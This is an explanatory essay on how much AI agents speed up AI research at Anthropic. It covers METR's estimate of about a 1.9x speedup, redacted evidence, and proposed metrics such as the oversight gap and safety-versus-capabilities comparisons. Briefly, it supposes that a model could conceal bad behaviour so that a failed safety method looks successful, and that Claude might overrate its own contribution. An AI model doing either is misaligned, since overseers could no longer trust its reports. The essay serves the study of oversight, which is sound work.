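According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, so a day-long task counts for more than a ten-minute one. The ratings come partly from Claude. If Claude overrates its own part in the work, the 26% is too high. A new version of Claude could also change the score even if the work stayed the same.

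Anthropic's 26% is an estimated share of all its research work, while OpenAI's 46% is an estimate of how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive, so the two figures can't be compared. A company whose researchers delegated only easy tasks could have a high success rate and a low share.

If the work that Claude led took no time at all and everything else went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of

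1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because the work Claude leads still takes time and needs supervision.

### An outside estimate

METR tried to measure the speedup for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

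METR estimated that Anthropic's models were now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

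Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That is well above the 1.35 from Anthropic's 26%. If both measurements are roughly right, much of the benefit must come from Claude helping with work that people lead. Alternatively, benchmark scores may rise faster than research as a whole, because they mostly measure tasks with clear answers. METR limits its conclusion to such tasks, and its 80% is a judgment, not the result of a controlled experiment.

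Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that a chip shortage won't stop the acceleration soon. It doesn't settle the longer-term question, because METR didn't observe what happens when a company's supply of chips stops growing.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers speed up. Even Anthropic was unsure how large the speedup was. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two,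 and it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it could matter for policy if a company ties its safeguards to a particular number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

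### What the figures leave out

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 ways to measure the automation of AI research, because they think no single one is enough. The first is how well AI does on research tasks, which includes reproduction tests such as PaperBench. High scores on these tests can show that automation is getting closer, but they may not show how far away it still is, since real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves coordinating several projects. Most existing tests also focus on software engineering and don't test how well AI generates and chooses ideas.

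To find out how much agents help in practice, Chan and colleagues recommend experiments that compare people, agents, and people working with agents on the same tasks. These experiments are expensive, and their results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill. The study behind the 2.11 figure is a small example, although it had no group of agents working entirely alone.

Chan and colleagues also suggest looking at company spending. If computing makes up a growing share of research spending, agents may be replacing human labour. If a company moves chips from training new models to running agents for its own staff, that would be another sign. Neither sign is conclusive, because the company might be training larger models or serving more staff, so they advise reading the measures together.

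An overall speedup figure also doesn't show which research is getting faster. Safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. For example, a model might conceal bad behaviour and make a failed safety method look successful. If agents doubled the pace of capabilities research but sped up safety research by only 20%, the average would look good even though safety was falling behind. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to compare the two, and think tests and staff surveys are the easiest way to start.

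Success rates and time savings also don't measure how many mistakes get through. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Faster agents can widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. Companies could track the gap by recording what proportion of AI-generated work turns out to have defects and how closely someone had checked that work. This would take more effort than counting agents or lines of code, because many defects are found only much later.

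Anthropic has since begun publishing figures on oversight and compute, and OpenAI now reports how its researchers allocate their time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) welcomes the added visibility but objects that none of Anthropic's measures shows whether staff still understand the research. A researcher who approves an agent's experiments without understanding them would still count as supervising them in some of these statistics. The paper also points out that the companies haven't set levels of these metrics at which they would limit automation.
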